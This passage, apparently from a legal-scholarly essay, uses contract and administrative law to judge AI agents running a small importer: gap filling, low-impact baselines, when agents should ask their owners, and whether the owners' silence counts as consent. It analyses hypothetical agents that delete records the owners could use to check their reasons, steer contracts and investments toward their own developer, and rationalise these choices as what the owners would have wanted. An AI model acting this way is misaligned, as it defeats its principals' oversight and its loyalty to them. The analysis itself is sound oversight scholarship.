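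A harder problem is that the parties may have had no common wish for a court to reconstruct. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that some terms only divide the gains between the two sides. If a buyer pays a month earlier, the seller gains roughly what the buyer loses, so no date is best for both. In one American case, the price formula in two companies' long-term contract to ship iron ore stopped working. The court found that any price from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton would be reasonable and ordered the two chief executives to meet and mediate future prices.

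Ben-Shahar proposes to fill such gaps in favor of the party with more bargaining power, since that party would probably have got its way. He admits that the idea seems unfair at first, but answers that a strong party can contract out of any other default, so a rule that favors the weaker party achieves little. He compares the problem to a parent who tells a child to "mow the lawn". If the child mows only the front yard and the parent meant both yards, the parent's meaning counts, because the parent had the power to set the task.

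The lawn example fits the owners and their agents well. The agents have no competing claim to the company's money, so there is no bargain between them and the owners to imitate. The test is what the owners would have told the agents to do.

Ben-Shahar's proposal is less attractive for the importer's other relationships. If one owner held 70 percent of the shares, it would favor her view of what to do with the stranded cargo, but it would give no answer if each owner held half. The company that developed the importer's AI model is probably in a stronger position than the importer, so the proposal would fill any gap about fees in the rental agreement in the developer's favor. A court might accept that between two businesses, but an agent would be disloyal if it filled gaps in the owners' instructions the same way and sent its developer every contract the developer had the power to demand.

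Stone's *Democratic Defaults* is more helpful when the owners disagree. She argues that a court filling a gap should give the parties a fair starting point for deciding together now that the question has come up, rather than imitate what they would have agreed to when they signed. She favors majoritarian defaults because they show both sides what is typical without favoring either. The importer's agents could tell the owners what most companies do with refrigerated cargo in a closed port and let them argue from there, although the cargo may spoil before they decide.

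Burton rejects the hypothetical bargain more completely. A judge using it has to imagine what the parties would have agreed to in a world without bargaining costs, where Burton thinks few contract terms, if any, would exist. He wants courts to supply the term that the parties *should* have adopted to make the deal more valuable. This may be sensible for a commercial contract, but it is riskier as a baseline for AI agents because it would let them replace the owners' preferences with their own view of what is good for the business.

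The agents have read years of these two owners' emails and may know them better than any auditor does, so they are well placed to predict the answer. But their own conduct is in question. An agent that preferred the developer's computing could say that the owners would have preferred it too, and after hearing the agent's reasons, the owners might find it hard to prove otherwise, even to themselves. Experiments can test how well anyone can infer terms that people left unstated.

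### Doing nothing

A court can also decline to fill a gap. American courts supply a missing price, but they generally will not enforce a sales contract that names no quantity. Ayres and Gertner count this as a penalty default, because the parties can name a quantity far more easily than a court can work one out. Stone adds that the parties may prefer a court to leave their contract as written if the court would probably guess their wishes badly.

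Researchers on AI side effects turned the idea of doing nothing into a formal baseline. They wanted to prevent accidents like the broken vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody had switched the system on. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), compared several such baselines. In simplified form, their system maximizes

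task reward − β × average over s of max(R(s′, s) − R(s_t, s), 0)

where s_t is the actual state of the world and s′ is the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing, which is the inaction baseline. R(s′, s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the system could get from s′ to some other state s. The system therefore pays for every possibility it closes off. If there are 100 possible states and an action makes 10 of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.1β, where β sets how much side effects count.

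The formula suits the importer's records surprisingly well. Deleting the messages permanently prevents the owners from checking the agents' reasons, while keeping them rules out almost no later options. The formula therefore counts against deletion even though no instruction forbids it.

The baseline can also lead a system to undo its own work. Suppose a system earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it off the edge. The vase would have broken without the system, so if the system is penalized for every difference from that outcome, it may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the system can't avoid a penalty by putting it back.

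Later work changed the measure more than the basic comparison. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli penalized changes in a system's ability to achieve a set of other goals, and found that these goals could be randomly generated. Turner and other colleagues then got the method to work in a larger, more complicated game. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi made a version of the method one of five ranked objectives, below deference to people and above the task.

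For a business, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as doing nothing. If the company already deletes messages after 30 days, doing nothing could mean letting the deletions continue or not deleting anything. When a computing contract expires, it could mean renewing with the same supplier or leaving the company without computers. Even where the meaning is clear, the result can be absurd. At the closed port, doing nothing lets the cargo rot, and no owner would call that faithful just because the agents had caused no side effects.

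Inaction works best as a baseline for irreversible decisions that can wait. It is a poor baseline for the idle cash, because the owners told their agents to invest it.

### Ask, or bear the loss

Under a penalty default, the organization could ask the owners how to fill a gap, or guess and bear the consequences if it guessed wrong. Whether this is better than following the majority depends on what the owners know and how hard it is to ask them.

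Suppose 100 people each own a similar importer. Eighty want their agents to delete old messages after a year (X), and 20 want to keep them permanently (Y). An owner who gets the wrong result loses 10, and an owner who speaks up to change the default spends 3.

| Rule | What happens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default X, and the minority knows of it | 20 owners speak up at 3 each | 60 |
| Default X, and the minority does not know | 20 owners get the wrong result at 10 each | 200 |
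| Default Y, and the majority opts out | 80 owners speak up at 3 each | 240 |
| Ask every owner, at 0.5 a question | 100 questions | 50 |
| Ask every owner, at 3 a question | 100 questions | 300 |

Default X, the majority's rule, costs more than three times as much if the minority does not know about it. If half of the minority knows, it costs 130. Default Y is worse either way, and would cost 800 if the majority did not know about it. Asking everyone is better than default X only if each question costs less than 0.6 when the whole minority knows about the default, or less than 2 when none of the minority does.

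Making it easier to opt out does not help people who don't know the default exists. In *Regulating Opt Out*, Ayres (2012) studied altering rules, which determine what a party must do to displace a default. He argues that lawmakers should weigh the cost of opting out against the cost of errors. An importer might require a signed instruction so that its agents don't mistake an owner's passing remark for a change of policy. If a simpler procedure cut the cost of opting out from 3 to 1, default X would cost 20 with an informed minority. With an uninformed minority it would still cost 200, because none of them would opt out.

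The penalty should fall on the organization because only its agents know when a question has come up. The miller in *Hadley* knew that a delay would be expensive and that he was handing over a parcel, so he had reason to speak up. The owners of an AI-run organization know what they want, or could work it out, but they don't know that there is a choice to make. A rule that penalized their silence would punish people who had no occasion to speak, while the agents can always describe the choice and ask.

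The penalty needs care, though, because an organization's losses fall on its owners. If a court fined the importer whenever its agents failed to ask, the two people the court was trying to protect would pay. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, describes a similar failure. Courts read unclear insurance policies against the insurer, which ought to push insurers to write clearly. But she argues that insurers have little reason to do so as long as their competitors face the same penalty and customers end up paying for it.

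To work, a penalty must fall on whoever can change how the agents behave. The rental agreement could make the developer refund its profit on any contract the agents awarded it without telling the owners. The owners could also reverse a choice the agents made without asking, or take that kind of decision away from them. Where neither is possible, an auditor could at least resolve doubts about an undisclosed choice against the agents, and treat deletion after 30 days as too early until somebody justifies it.

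Too harsh a penalty would lead the agents to ask about everything, and the importer's owners cannot answer 3,000 questions a day. The 100-owner example suggests a limit. If p is the chance that the agents' best guess is wrong, L the loss from a wrong guess and q the cost of a question, asking pays when

p × L > q

If p is 0.2 and L is 10, a question is worth up to 2, the same threshold as before. For the choice of a courier, L may be a few cents, so the agents should choose without asking.

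The agents would usually have to estimate p and L themselves, and they could go wrong by judging each computing contract separately. On a single contract with two equal offers, L is zero, so the agents never need to ask. But a hundred such contracts could leave the company dependent on its model's developer, which its owners might well mind. The agents would have to apply the test to the whole series of contracts and ask the owners before signing the first one.

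## Telling delegated discretion from unforeseen situations

There is no point in asking the owners about a decision they have already left to the agents, and people often leave decisions to others by writing nothing. The importer's owners never specified how many prawns to buy each week, because they want the agents to choose quantities. This is delegated discretion, a decision that principals leave to the agent on purpose. The owners also never specified what to do when a port closes with the company's cargo inside, because neither of them thought of it. This is an unforeseen contingency, a situation the principals never considered when they gave their direction.

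The two omissions look the same on paper. Agents that took both as permission might spend several hundred thousand dollars at the port without considering what the owners wanted, while agents that took neither as permission would have to ask the owners even about the prawns.

### Why people leave things out

Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) builds on a 1968 article by the contract scholar Allan Farnsworth and describes three reasons why a contract may lack a term. The parties may have known that they disagreed and not wanted to argue about it before signing. They may have shared an understanding but thought it not worth writing down. Or they may not have thought about the matter, which could be an unusual event, such as a container ship getting stuck in the Suez Canal, or an ordinary one, such as a storm.

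The importer's owners may have written nothing about their agents' messages for several reasons. They may both have assumed that a company keeps its papers for years, in which case agents that delete messages after 30 days are going against a shared understanding. They may have dropped the subject because one wanted to keep the messages and the other feared they would turn up in a lawsuit. In that case, deletion violates no joint wish, but it gives one owner what she wanted at the other's expense. Or neither may have known that the messages existed, and then the best anyone can do is work out what they would have said.

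Arbel and Hoffman think the rest of a contract remains good evidence in two of these cases. When parties leave out something they agree on, the terms they did include show which matters they thought worth writing down. Even an oversight is evidence of what kind of people they are and what kind of deal they were making. But if the parties disagreed, there is no shared preference to recover, and a court that fills the gap at all should pay little attention to what they would have wanted. Arbel and Hoffman call these the "true gaps" and believe they are rarer than scholars suppose. Their evidence is an experiment in which language models usually recovered terms removed from real contracts. Since the parties had agreed on those terms, the experiment can't show how common disagreement is.

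They also concede that the categories overlap, because not thinking about something can be a choice. An owner who never asks what records her company keeps may have decided that such details aren't worth her time, which is close to leaving them to the agents.

Delegation has only a small place in this scheme. Arbel and Hoffman mention that parties sometimes expect someone other than a judge to fill a gap later, and they treat this much like a disagreement. That may be reasonable for a contract between two firms, but owners normally expect the agents who run their company to fill gaps.

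### Vague words as a way to delegate

Gaps are harder to explain than they seem, because a single sentence can close them. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) gives the example of a seller who promises to deliver a blue widget on a certain day for $10,000. The promise applies whatever happens, so in a lawyer's sense the contract has no gap, even if it turns out to be a bad deal. Similarly, the importer's owners could have covered every remaining decision with one line telling the agents to use their judgment.

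In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) treat vague terms as a way of choosing who decides, and when. If a contract calls for a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties have settled at the start what counts as performance. If it calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", a court will decide later whether weight, color or something else matters. The parties know their business better than a court can, but the court will know what happened after they signed. So precise terms work well when the parties' knowledge matters most, and vague terms when the right answer depends on later events. The importer's owners could set a minimum margin of 12 percent because they know their trade. The best place for idle cash depends on next year's interest rates and on when the next shipment falls due, which the agents will know but the owners don't yet.

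Vague terms are also harder to game. A baseball team that paid a player for each home run would get home runs even when it needed something else, so teams more often pay bonuses for overall honors such as a place on the All-Star team. Scott and Triantis argue that a standard like "best efforts" works similarly, because an agent who can't tell which measure a court will choose does best by working hard at everything.

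This advantage depends on somebody judging the work afterward. A vague contract term delegates that judgment to a court with no stake in the outcome. But owners who write "as you see fit" delegate it to the agents whose conduct is in question, and if the owners don't check the results, nobody else will.

Scott and Triantis say that when a document is precise about some things and has no vague terms for the rest, courts should take it as an instruction not to intervene. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil, for example, tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for one kind of crude oil. After new regulation in the 1970s, the published price stopped following the market, and the court declined to pick a replacement. The companies could have added "or any other appropriate index" but hadn't. In a similar dispute between Alcoa and the Essex Group, another court rewrote the price formula on its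 own initiative, and critics objected that nothing showed the parties wanted it to.

By this reasoning, the importer's owners gave no discretion over records or computing, because their instruction about cash shows that they knew how to grant it. But the inference assumes that people choose their words carefully, and two food traders drafting a page of instructions may not have. The same inference would also bring the company to a halt if the agents applied it to prawns. Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design*, doubts that the theory describes even professional negotiators, who hide information from each other, care more about their own costs than joint costs, and cannot work out the costs and benefits of every term.

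### When the principals could not agree

The usual default rules cause trouble when parties have left a matter open because they disagree. Majoritarian and penalty defaults both fill the gap with a definite term, so the parties cannot have a binding deal and still keep a veto over the open point. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) proposes a rule that lets a party enforce the deal only on the terms most favorable to the other side, within reason.

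In Ben-Shahar's example, a landlord and a tenant agree on everything except the rent, and reasonable rents run from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A court might set the rent at $4,000 as the typical term, or at $3,000 to penalize the landlord for drafting a vague lease. Under Ben-Shahar's rule, the tenant can enforce the lease only at $5,000 and the landlord only at $3,000. The party being held to the lease can't object, because they get the best terms they could have hoped for. An American court did something similar for a buyer who had agreed to purchase 16 acres of a 450-acre property without settling which ones. It let the buyer enforce the sale, but only for a parcel that the seller would choose.

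Ben-Shahar limits the rule to deliberate disagreements and would keep the usual defaults for other gaps.

Even "as you see fit" can hide a disagreement. Suppose the importer's owners argued about the idle cash, one wanting shares and the other a bank deposit, and wrote those words to end the argument. If they meant the agents to settle it, as an arbitrator would, the agents may choose either. But if each owner expected to be able to object later, agents that buy shares have overruled one of them. Ben-Shahar's rule is awkward to apply here because the money has to be somewhere while the owners disagree. Another of his ideas may fit better. Some software sets no default and will not continue until the user picks an option. If the agents know of a disagreement and the decision can wait, they could likewise hold off until the owners choose.

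### When vagueness is convenient

Principals may have a worse reason to be vague. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied it in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, using a common test of honesty. Participants see a die roll and report the result, and they can earn more by lying because higher reports earn more money. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Some of those with a machine had to write an explicit rule for each number, such as reporting a 2 whenever the die showed 2. Others only set a dial somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit.

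About 95 percent of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who gave the machine explicit rules and only 12 to 16 percent of those who used the dial. The machine could raise profits only by misreporting, so anyone who turned the dial toward profit was in effect asking it to lie. But they never had to explicitly tell it to lie, and the researchers think this made cheating easier.

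Köbis and colleagues assigned the dial to people, so the results show what people do when a vague instruction is available, but not how often they look for one. The sums at stake were also small. Still, a principal who leaves the details open may not be doing so out of trust.

This affects the baseline. Suppose one of the importer's owners tells the agents to get the containers out of the closed port and adds that she doesn't need to know how. If the quickest way is to bribe an official, she may have left out the method so that she could later deny asking for a bribe. Agents that acted on a correct prediction of what she wanted would pay it. But agency law obliges agents to follow only lawful instructions. They would have no duty to pay the bribe if she ordered it, so they can hardly have one when she only hints at it.

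### What silence means in a statute

Public law has a similar problem when Congress gives an agency a task and leaves some questions open. For forty years, American courts followed the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*. If a statute was "silent or ambiguous" on a question, a court had to accept any permissible answer the agency gave, even one the court would not have chosen, as Craig (2025) explains. The courts presumed that Congress had meant the agency to decide.

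The U.S. Supreme Court ended that presumption in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had required Atlantic herring boats to pay for the observers they had to carry. Congress had expressly made some other fishing fleets pay but had said nothing about Atlantic herring. Under *Chevron*, a court could treat the omission as room for the agency to decide. It could equally be argued that Congress would have mentioned herring boats if it had wanted to charge them. The Court held that judges must use their own judgment to find the best reading of a statute and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. It sent the case back without deciding who should pay.

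The best reading may still be that Congress left the choice to the agency. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, quote the Court's examples: Congress may expressly let an agency define a term, empower it to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then checks where the agency's authority ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. Goodson (2025) points out that such flexible words aren't ambiguous, because they are plainly open-ended. If the importer's owners had told the agents to buy "notes", the agents would have to find out which kind the owners meant. They don't need to look for a specific meaning in "as you see fit", because it leaves the choice to them.

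Explicit delegations are common. Harvard EELP's *Legal Analysis* reports that just nine environmental and natural resources statutes contain more than 1,500 provisions giving agencies discretion.

The result depends heavily on whether a court finds a delegation. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision.

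| How the court treated the statute | Cases | Agency's reading upheld |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled its meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The text was ambiguous, with no delegation | 49 | 27 (55%) |

The same judges decided both whether there was a delegation and whether the agency won, so some may have found a delegation because they already thought the agency was right. An auditor of the importer could make the same mistake by calling a decision "delegated" because it turned out well.

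Judges also disagree about which words delegate. Goodwin and Holm list terms, such as "offense" and "crime of child abuse", that courts could arguably have read as grants of discretion but didn't. *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright* (Walker and Corcoran, 2026) describes an opinion by Judge Bush, who would recognize a delegation only where Congress had clearly stated one. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?*, quotes another court, which held that even "reasonable" does not delegate discretion unless the statute makes the agency's own finding or judgment the test. Otherwise, the court reasoned, judges would bring *Chevron* back under another name. But the foundation also reports that in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an agency's rules under an express power to set "reasonable conditions" on the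 use of pandemic relief money.

The owners' instruction about cash would probably pass the strictest of these tests, because "as you see fit" leaves the decision to the agents' own judgment. "Invest it sensibly" might not, because the owners or an auditor could judge for themselves what was sensible and conclude that the agents had got it wrong.

The comparison has limits. Hickman and Wildermuth would give the lighter kind of review to rules made under a specific grant of authority. When an agency relies only on its general power to make rules, they would have judges decide for themselves. On that approach, a shop manager like Luna, who has one broad instruction, would have hardly any discretion. But Congress can give agencies detailed powers and leave the rest to courts, while a shop has no court to decide matters such as its opening hours.

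### How far "as you see fit" goes

Even a clear grant of discretion has limits. Deborah DeMott, a scholar of agency law, imagines the owner of a menagerie who tells his manager to spend $100,000 on animals "as you see fit". If the manager buys elephants, she is within her discretion even though the owner dislikes them. Buying cobras may be outside it. If she sells the menagerie a giraffe from her own collection, she breaches her duty to the owner even if the price is fair.

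The elephants show why delegated matters need a different baseline. Asking what the owners would have chosen makes sense when they never considered a matter. But if they handed the choice over, the agents may choose something the owners would not have, and the owners' displeasure doesn't prove the agents unfaithful. Faithfulness then depends on whether the choice is of the kind the owners handed over and whether the agents made it for the owners' benefit.

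The cobras are harder because the instruction's wording covers them. A cobra is an animal, and the manager saw fit to buy it. But someone who gives such an instruction usually has a range of purchases in mind, and if their menagerie has no venomous animals and nobody trained to handle them, that range probably didn't include cobras. To find the range, one can compare the stakes with those the principal was dealing with at the time, and ask whether the situation already existed. If the importer's owners knew that its model developer was already selling computing when they wrote their instructions, their silence might mean that they didn't mind. Nothing can be inferred from their silence if the developer entered that business a year later.

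Suppose the company had about $400,000 in idle cash when the owners told the agents to invest it as they saw fit.

| What the agents do | Do the words cover it? | Stakes | Did the situation exist then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put $300,000 in government bonds | Yes | Ordinary | Yes |
| Put $10,000 in a kind of fund launched last month | Yes | Small | No |
| Lend $400,000 to a struggling fish farm | Doubtful | All the idle cash | Yes |
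| Put a $3 million insurance payment into shares | Yes | 7.5 times the usual sum | No |

The bonds are clearly within the agents' discretion. The new fund probably is too, although the owners can't have had it in mind. People delegate partly because they can't foresee every option, so a product's newness should matter little when the sum is small and it resembles ones they knew. The loan is more like the cobras. It is an investment in a loose sense, but owners who speak of idle cash probably expect to get it back when they need it.

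The signs conflict if the insurer has paid $3 million for the cargo lost at the port. The money is idle cash, so the wording favors discretion. But the amount and the circumstances count against discretion, since nobody was thinking of $3 million when the company had $400,000.

The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Biden v. Nebraska* in 2023. Congress had allowed the Secretary of Education to "waive or modify" rules on student aid during a national emergency, and the Secretary relied on those words to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The majority held that they did not authorize the cancellation. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress delegates broadly because circumstances change.

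For the importer, the size of the sum should usually outweigh the breadth of the wording. People choose general words with ordinary cases in mind, and the cost of misreading them grows with the amount. The grant still stands, so the agents can keep investing about $400,000 as they see fit and hold the other $2.6 million in a bank deposit, which is acceptable on either reading. If a deposit pays 3 percent a year and bonds pay 5, waiting a month costs the owners about $4,300. If the agents had bought shares with the $2.6 million and the market had fallen by 20 percent, the owners would have lost $520,000. The deposit is only a temporary solution, though, because after a year it would have cost $52,000, and owners who had meant "all our cash, however much" could fairly complain.

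None of these signs would reveal the problem in the giraffe case. Suppose the agents put $300,000 into new bonds issued by their model's developer, at the market rate. The wording covers the purchase, the sum is ordinary, and the developer may have been selling bonds for years. An AI agent has no collection of its own to sell from, but its developer's interests are the nearest equivalent, as in Riedl and Desai's example of the agent that paid $450 to favor its provider's partner. The owners let the agents choose freely among investments for the company's benefit. Even if the owners would be happy for the money to help the developer too, the agents need their consent to that.

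## Past conduct as a baseline in contract law

People can consent to something without saying so. If the importer's owners see purchases of the developer's bonds in the accounts every month and never object, the agents could argue that the owners have accepted the purchases. Contract law often deals with such arguments and sets conditions for when silence counts as acceptance.

### Three kinds of past conduct

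The Uniform Commercial Code lets courts use three kinds of conduct to interpret an agreement or add to it. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014).

A course of performance is repeated conduct under the present agreement. It counts only if the other party knew the nature of the conduct, had a chance to object, and accepted it or let it pass. A course of dealing is conduct under earlier agreements between the same parties that gives them a common basis for understanding each other. A usage of trade is a practice that people in a place or trade follow so regularly that the parties can expect each other to follow it.

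Suppose the importer buys prawns every week from one fishery, and their contract does not settle who pays for the ice. If the fishery has paid every week under this contract and the importer knows it, that is a course of performance. If the fishery paid under last year's contract, that is a course of dealing. If fisheries on that coast generally pay, that is a usage of trade.

Courts read course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade as consistent with the written terms if they reasonably can. If they can't, the written terms come first, followed by the other three in that order. A course of performance can also show that a party waived or changed a written term.

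Under the Code, a usage of trade can bind a company that "should be aware" of it, but a company accepts a course of performance only "with knowledge". The difference makes sense because a company can learn a trade's customs by asking around, while the other party to a contract may be the only one who knows what it has been doing. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which Open Casebook's *Contract Law* reproduces, sets the same two conditions, knowledge and an opportunity to object, for contracts in general.

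### Nanakuli and the price of asphalt

*Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company, Inc* (1981) shows how far conduct can qualify a written term. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided the case. Nanakuli, a paving company in Hawaii, bought its asphalt from Shell under a long-term contract signed in 1969. The contract set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery", which on its own let Shell charge whatever price it had posted when the asphalt arrived.

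But Nanakuli bid for government paving jobs at fixed prices, and government agencies refused to let pavers pass on later price increases. Suppliers on Oahu therefore practiced what they called price protection. When they raised prices, they kept charging the old price for work a paver had already committed to.

Shell twice held its old price after announcing an increase. When it announced a rise from $35 to $40 a ton for September 1970, it kept charging $35 for four months. When it announced a rise to $44 for January 1971, it kept charging $40 for three months. On January 4, 1974, Nanakuli received a letter raising the price from $44 to $76, and this time Shell refused to hold the old price. Nanakuli had already committed 7,200 tons to jobs at the old price, so the increase would cost it about $230,000.

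By then, the Shell managers who had negotiated the contract were gone, and their three replacements had never seen it. One told another to search the files for written proof of past price protection, but he found nothing from before 1972, because Shell had reorganized its departments that year. Neither asked Shell's representative in Hawaii, who had dealt with Nanakuli since 1964.

A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, largely because Shell had told its customers in a November 1970 letter that it would no longer guarantee prices without a firm contract for each project. The judge thought Nanakuli should have complied if it wanted price protection. He also thought the price term was clear.

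The appeals court reinstated the verdict. It reasoned that if price protection was part of the 1969 agreement, Shell could not end it by sending a letter. It also reasoned that price protection did not contradict the posted price, because it was an exception that applied only when prices rose and only to work already committed. A term letting the buyer set the price, the court said, would be a real contradiction.

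In addition to evidence of Shell's own conduct, Nanakuli showed that the other suppliers to Oahu's pavers routinely gave price protection, and Shell could not point to one that had refused it before 1974. Judge Kennedy agreed with the result but warned that juries should not create such specific terms out of a general idea of good faith. He wanted such terms to rest on well-established custom or some other objective standard of which the parties had clear notice.

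### A favor or an understanding

Shell argued that it had merely waived the posted price in 1970 and 1971, as favors to Nanakuli, and had kept its right to charge that price next time. If so, its earlier conduct would not be evidence of what the contract required.

Under the Code's official comments, one occasion is not enough for a course of performance. Also under the comments, if it is hard to tell whether an act was a waiver or showed what the agreement meant, courts should prefer waiver where this is needed to keep contracts flexible and avoid surprise. The Ninth Circuit held that this preference applies only to ambiguous conduct, and that the jury could find Shell's conduct unambiguous. Shell had held its price only twice, but those were the only price rises under the contract before 1974, so it had done so every time the question came up. In a 1970 internal memo, one of the Shell managers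 who had negotiated the contract wrote that if Nanakuli would not accept the new price at once, Shell could "bargain" over the timing, which suggested that he thought Nanakuli had a right to some protection.

By this reasoning, the proportion of occasions matters more than the number. If the importer's owners let two of several thousand sales go through at an 11 percent margin, they have probably made two exceptions to their 12 percent minimum. If they knowingly let every sale to one hotel chain go through at 11 percent, they may have changed the rule for that customer.

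Shell's conduct was also persuasive because it cost Shell money, and companies seldom give up money they believe they are owed. The importer's agents give up nothing when they delete records that the owners could have used to check on them, so the deletions show only the agents' habits. Any evidence of what the owners want has to come from how the owners responded.

Past conduct can settle a question that neither side foresaw. In the Fifth Circuit's *Anadarko Petroleum Corporation v. Williams Alaska Petroleum, Incorporated* (2013), an oil producer and a refinery had based their price partly on credits for the quality of the oil. They estimated the credits each month and corrected the payment the month after. Years after the contracts ended, a regulator changed the method for measuring quality and applied the change to past deliveries, which gave the refinery a credit of more than $9 million.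 The refinery kept the money, pointing out that the contract required payment by the twentieth of the following month. The court ordered it to pay the producer, partly because the two companies had never treated the payment due on that date as final.

Similarly, the importer's owners might have approved paying extra several times to save delayed shipments. Those approvals would be some evidence of what they want done about the closed port, although the evidence gets weaker as the new payment gets larger.

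The same opinion also discusses a case that limits the use of past conduct. In *Frost National Bank v. L & F Distributors* (2005), the Texas Supreme Court saw no need to consider the parties' conduct because the contract's language was clear. Another of Nanakuli's arguments, that Shell set its price in bad faith by ignoring the trade's usual practice of giving notice, has found less support. In the Ninth Circuit's *Windy Cove, Inc. v. Circle K Stores Inc.* (2024), gas stations complained that their supplier did not use the industry's standard pricing formula. The court, applying California law, asked only whether the price was within the range that competitors charged. It described the view that departures from industry standards matter as "distinctly minority" and listed *Nanakuli* among the cases that took it. The ruling does not affect course of performance, but it makes trade practice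 a weaker check on a party with a written power to set the price.

### Flexible partners and strict arbitrators

The Uniform Commercial Code treats what people do under a contract as the best guide to what they meant by it. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein challenged this in *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996), a study of the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has arbitrated its members' disputes since 1896. Its arbitrators are trade experts, so they should be better than ordinary judges at interpreting merchants' conduct, but they do not let conduct or custom change a written term.

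Bernstein's explanation is that merchants follow different norms depending on whether they want to keep trading with each other. While they do, they accept a late delivery or adjust a price. When the relationship is over and they are fighting about money, they may prefer an arbitrator to apply the contract as written. Textile mills surveyed in 1997 similarly reported that they first tried to work disputes out with the other side and went to arbitration only if that failed. Bernstein argues that merchants will make fewer concessions if courts turn every concession into a term of the contract.

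Owners may be lenient with their agents for similar reasons. One of the importer's owners, who has set a 12 percent minimum, might let an 11 percent sale pass because the customer was in trouble or because the owner had no time to argue. If an auditor treated every such exception as a new rule, the owner would have to object to each one to keep her minimum.

Bernstein has also studied usage of trade. *The Myth Of Trade Usages* (Bernstein, 2018) describes attempts by American trade associations to write down their customs in the early twentieth century. Hay merchants could not agree on what a bale was. Textile merchants, most of them within three blocks of each other in Manhattan, took 18 years to produce a set of rules. In the late 1990s, Bernstein surveyed grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas. 72 percent said there were unwritten practices that they expected others to follow, but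 none could immediately give an example. After further questions, 65 percent gave one, but half of their examples were already in written rules, and most of the rest were maxims such as "My word is my bond".

*Custom in the Courts* (Bernstein 2015) examined reported cases on trade usage from 1970 to 2007. In most of them, the only proof of a custom came from the parties or their employees. Expert witnesses testified in at most 31.5 percent of cases, and nobody offered statistics on how often traders followed the practice. An auditor who wants to compare the importer with "what food importers do" will therefore probably have to collect the data.

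Defenders of the Code have several answers. Kraus and Walt (1999), in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy*, argue that critics count only half of the cost. A good method of interpretation should minimize

cost of misreading people + cost of making them write everything down

Suppose the importer has 200 recurring practices, and the owners need half an hour to write a rule for each, or 100 hours in total. If they rely on past conduct instead, the agents misread their wishes on 10 practices, and each mistake takes four hours to fix. Relying on conduct then takes 40 hours, which is less than writing the rules. With 30 mistakes it would take 120 hours, and the owners would do better to write the rules. Kraus and Walt expect such comparisons to favor conduct and custom for most commercial contracts, and they think lawmakers could fix many of the flaws that critics have found. But they concede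 that both sides are relying on intuitions about an empirical question. Bernstein's later study of court cases suggests that mistakes are more common than Kraus and Walt assumed.

Other defenders reply that Bernstein has shown at most that custom is a poor guide under some conditions. Her evidence on usage also does little to weaken the case for course of performance, because it is much easier to find out what two parties did than what a whole trade does. Her argument about concessions is more serious for the importer, since it applies even when everyone agrees on what happened.

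### Thirty days for eighteen months

Suppose the importer deletes its agents' messages after 30 days and has done so for 18 months. A monthly report to the owners has stated plainly that the company deletes these messages and that they include the agents' reasons for choosing suppliers. The owners read the reports and ask about other items, but never about this one.

The owners knew about the deletions and had 18 opportunities to object, which meets both conditions for a course of performance. An auditor could therefore reasonably treat 30 days as an accepted practice. But the owners accepted only what the report described. If the agents began deleting supplier quotations too, the owners' earlier silence would not count as acceptance of that. Nor would it have counted if the report had mentioned only "routine data maintenance", because the owners would not have known what the agents were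 deleting.

Now suppose that the agents delete the same messages on the same schedule but never mention it in their reports. A log on the company's system records every deletion, and the owners have the password. Their access doesn't show that they knew what the log contained, even though they could have looked at any time. At 3,000 decisions a day, it would have about 1.6 million entries after 18 months. In this version, 18 months of consistent deletion gives an auditor evidence of the agents' habits, but not of what the owners would accept.

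A report that the owners received but never opened is harder to judge, because they had the chance to object and one could fairly blame them for not reading it. But being at fault does not show what they wanted, so the unread report is no better evidence of their wishes than the unread log.

Even informed silence binds the importer's owners less than it would bind a company like Shell. Shell could not withdraw price protection on its own because Nanakuli had rights under its contract. The agents have no right to keep deleting messages, so if the owners tell them tomorrow to keep everything for a year, the 18 months of silence give the agents no ground to refuse. The owners' acceptance only affects how an auditor should judge what the agents did before the new instruction.

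The deletions can also destroy the evidence needed to settle such disputes. Shell's new managers misjudged their own company's practice partly because the old files were missing. If the importer replaced the model behind its agents, the new agents might likewise find no record of which practices the owners had approved, and they might have no one like the representative in Hawaii to ask.

### Agents that extend their own authority

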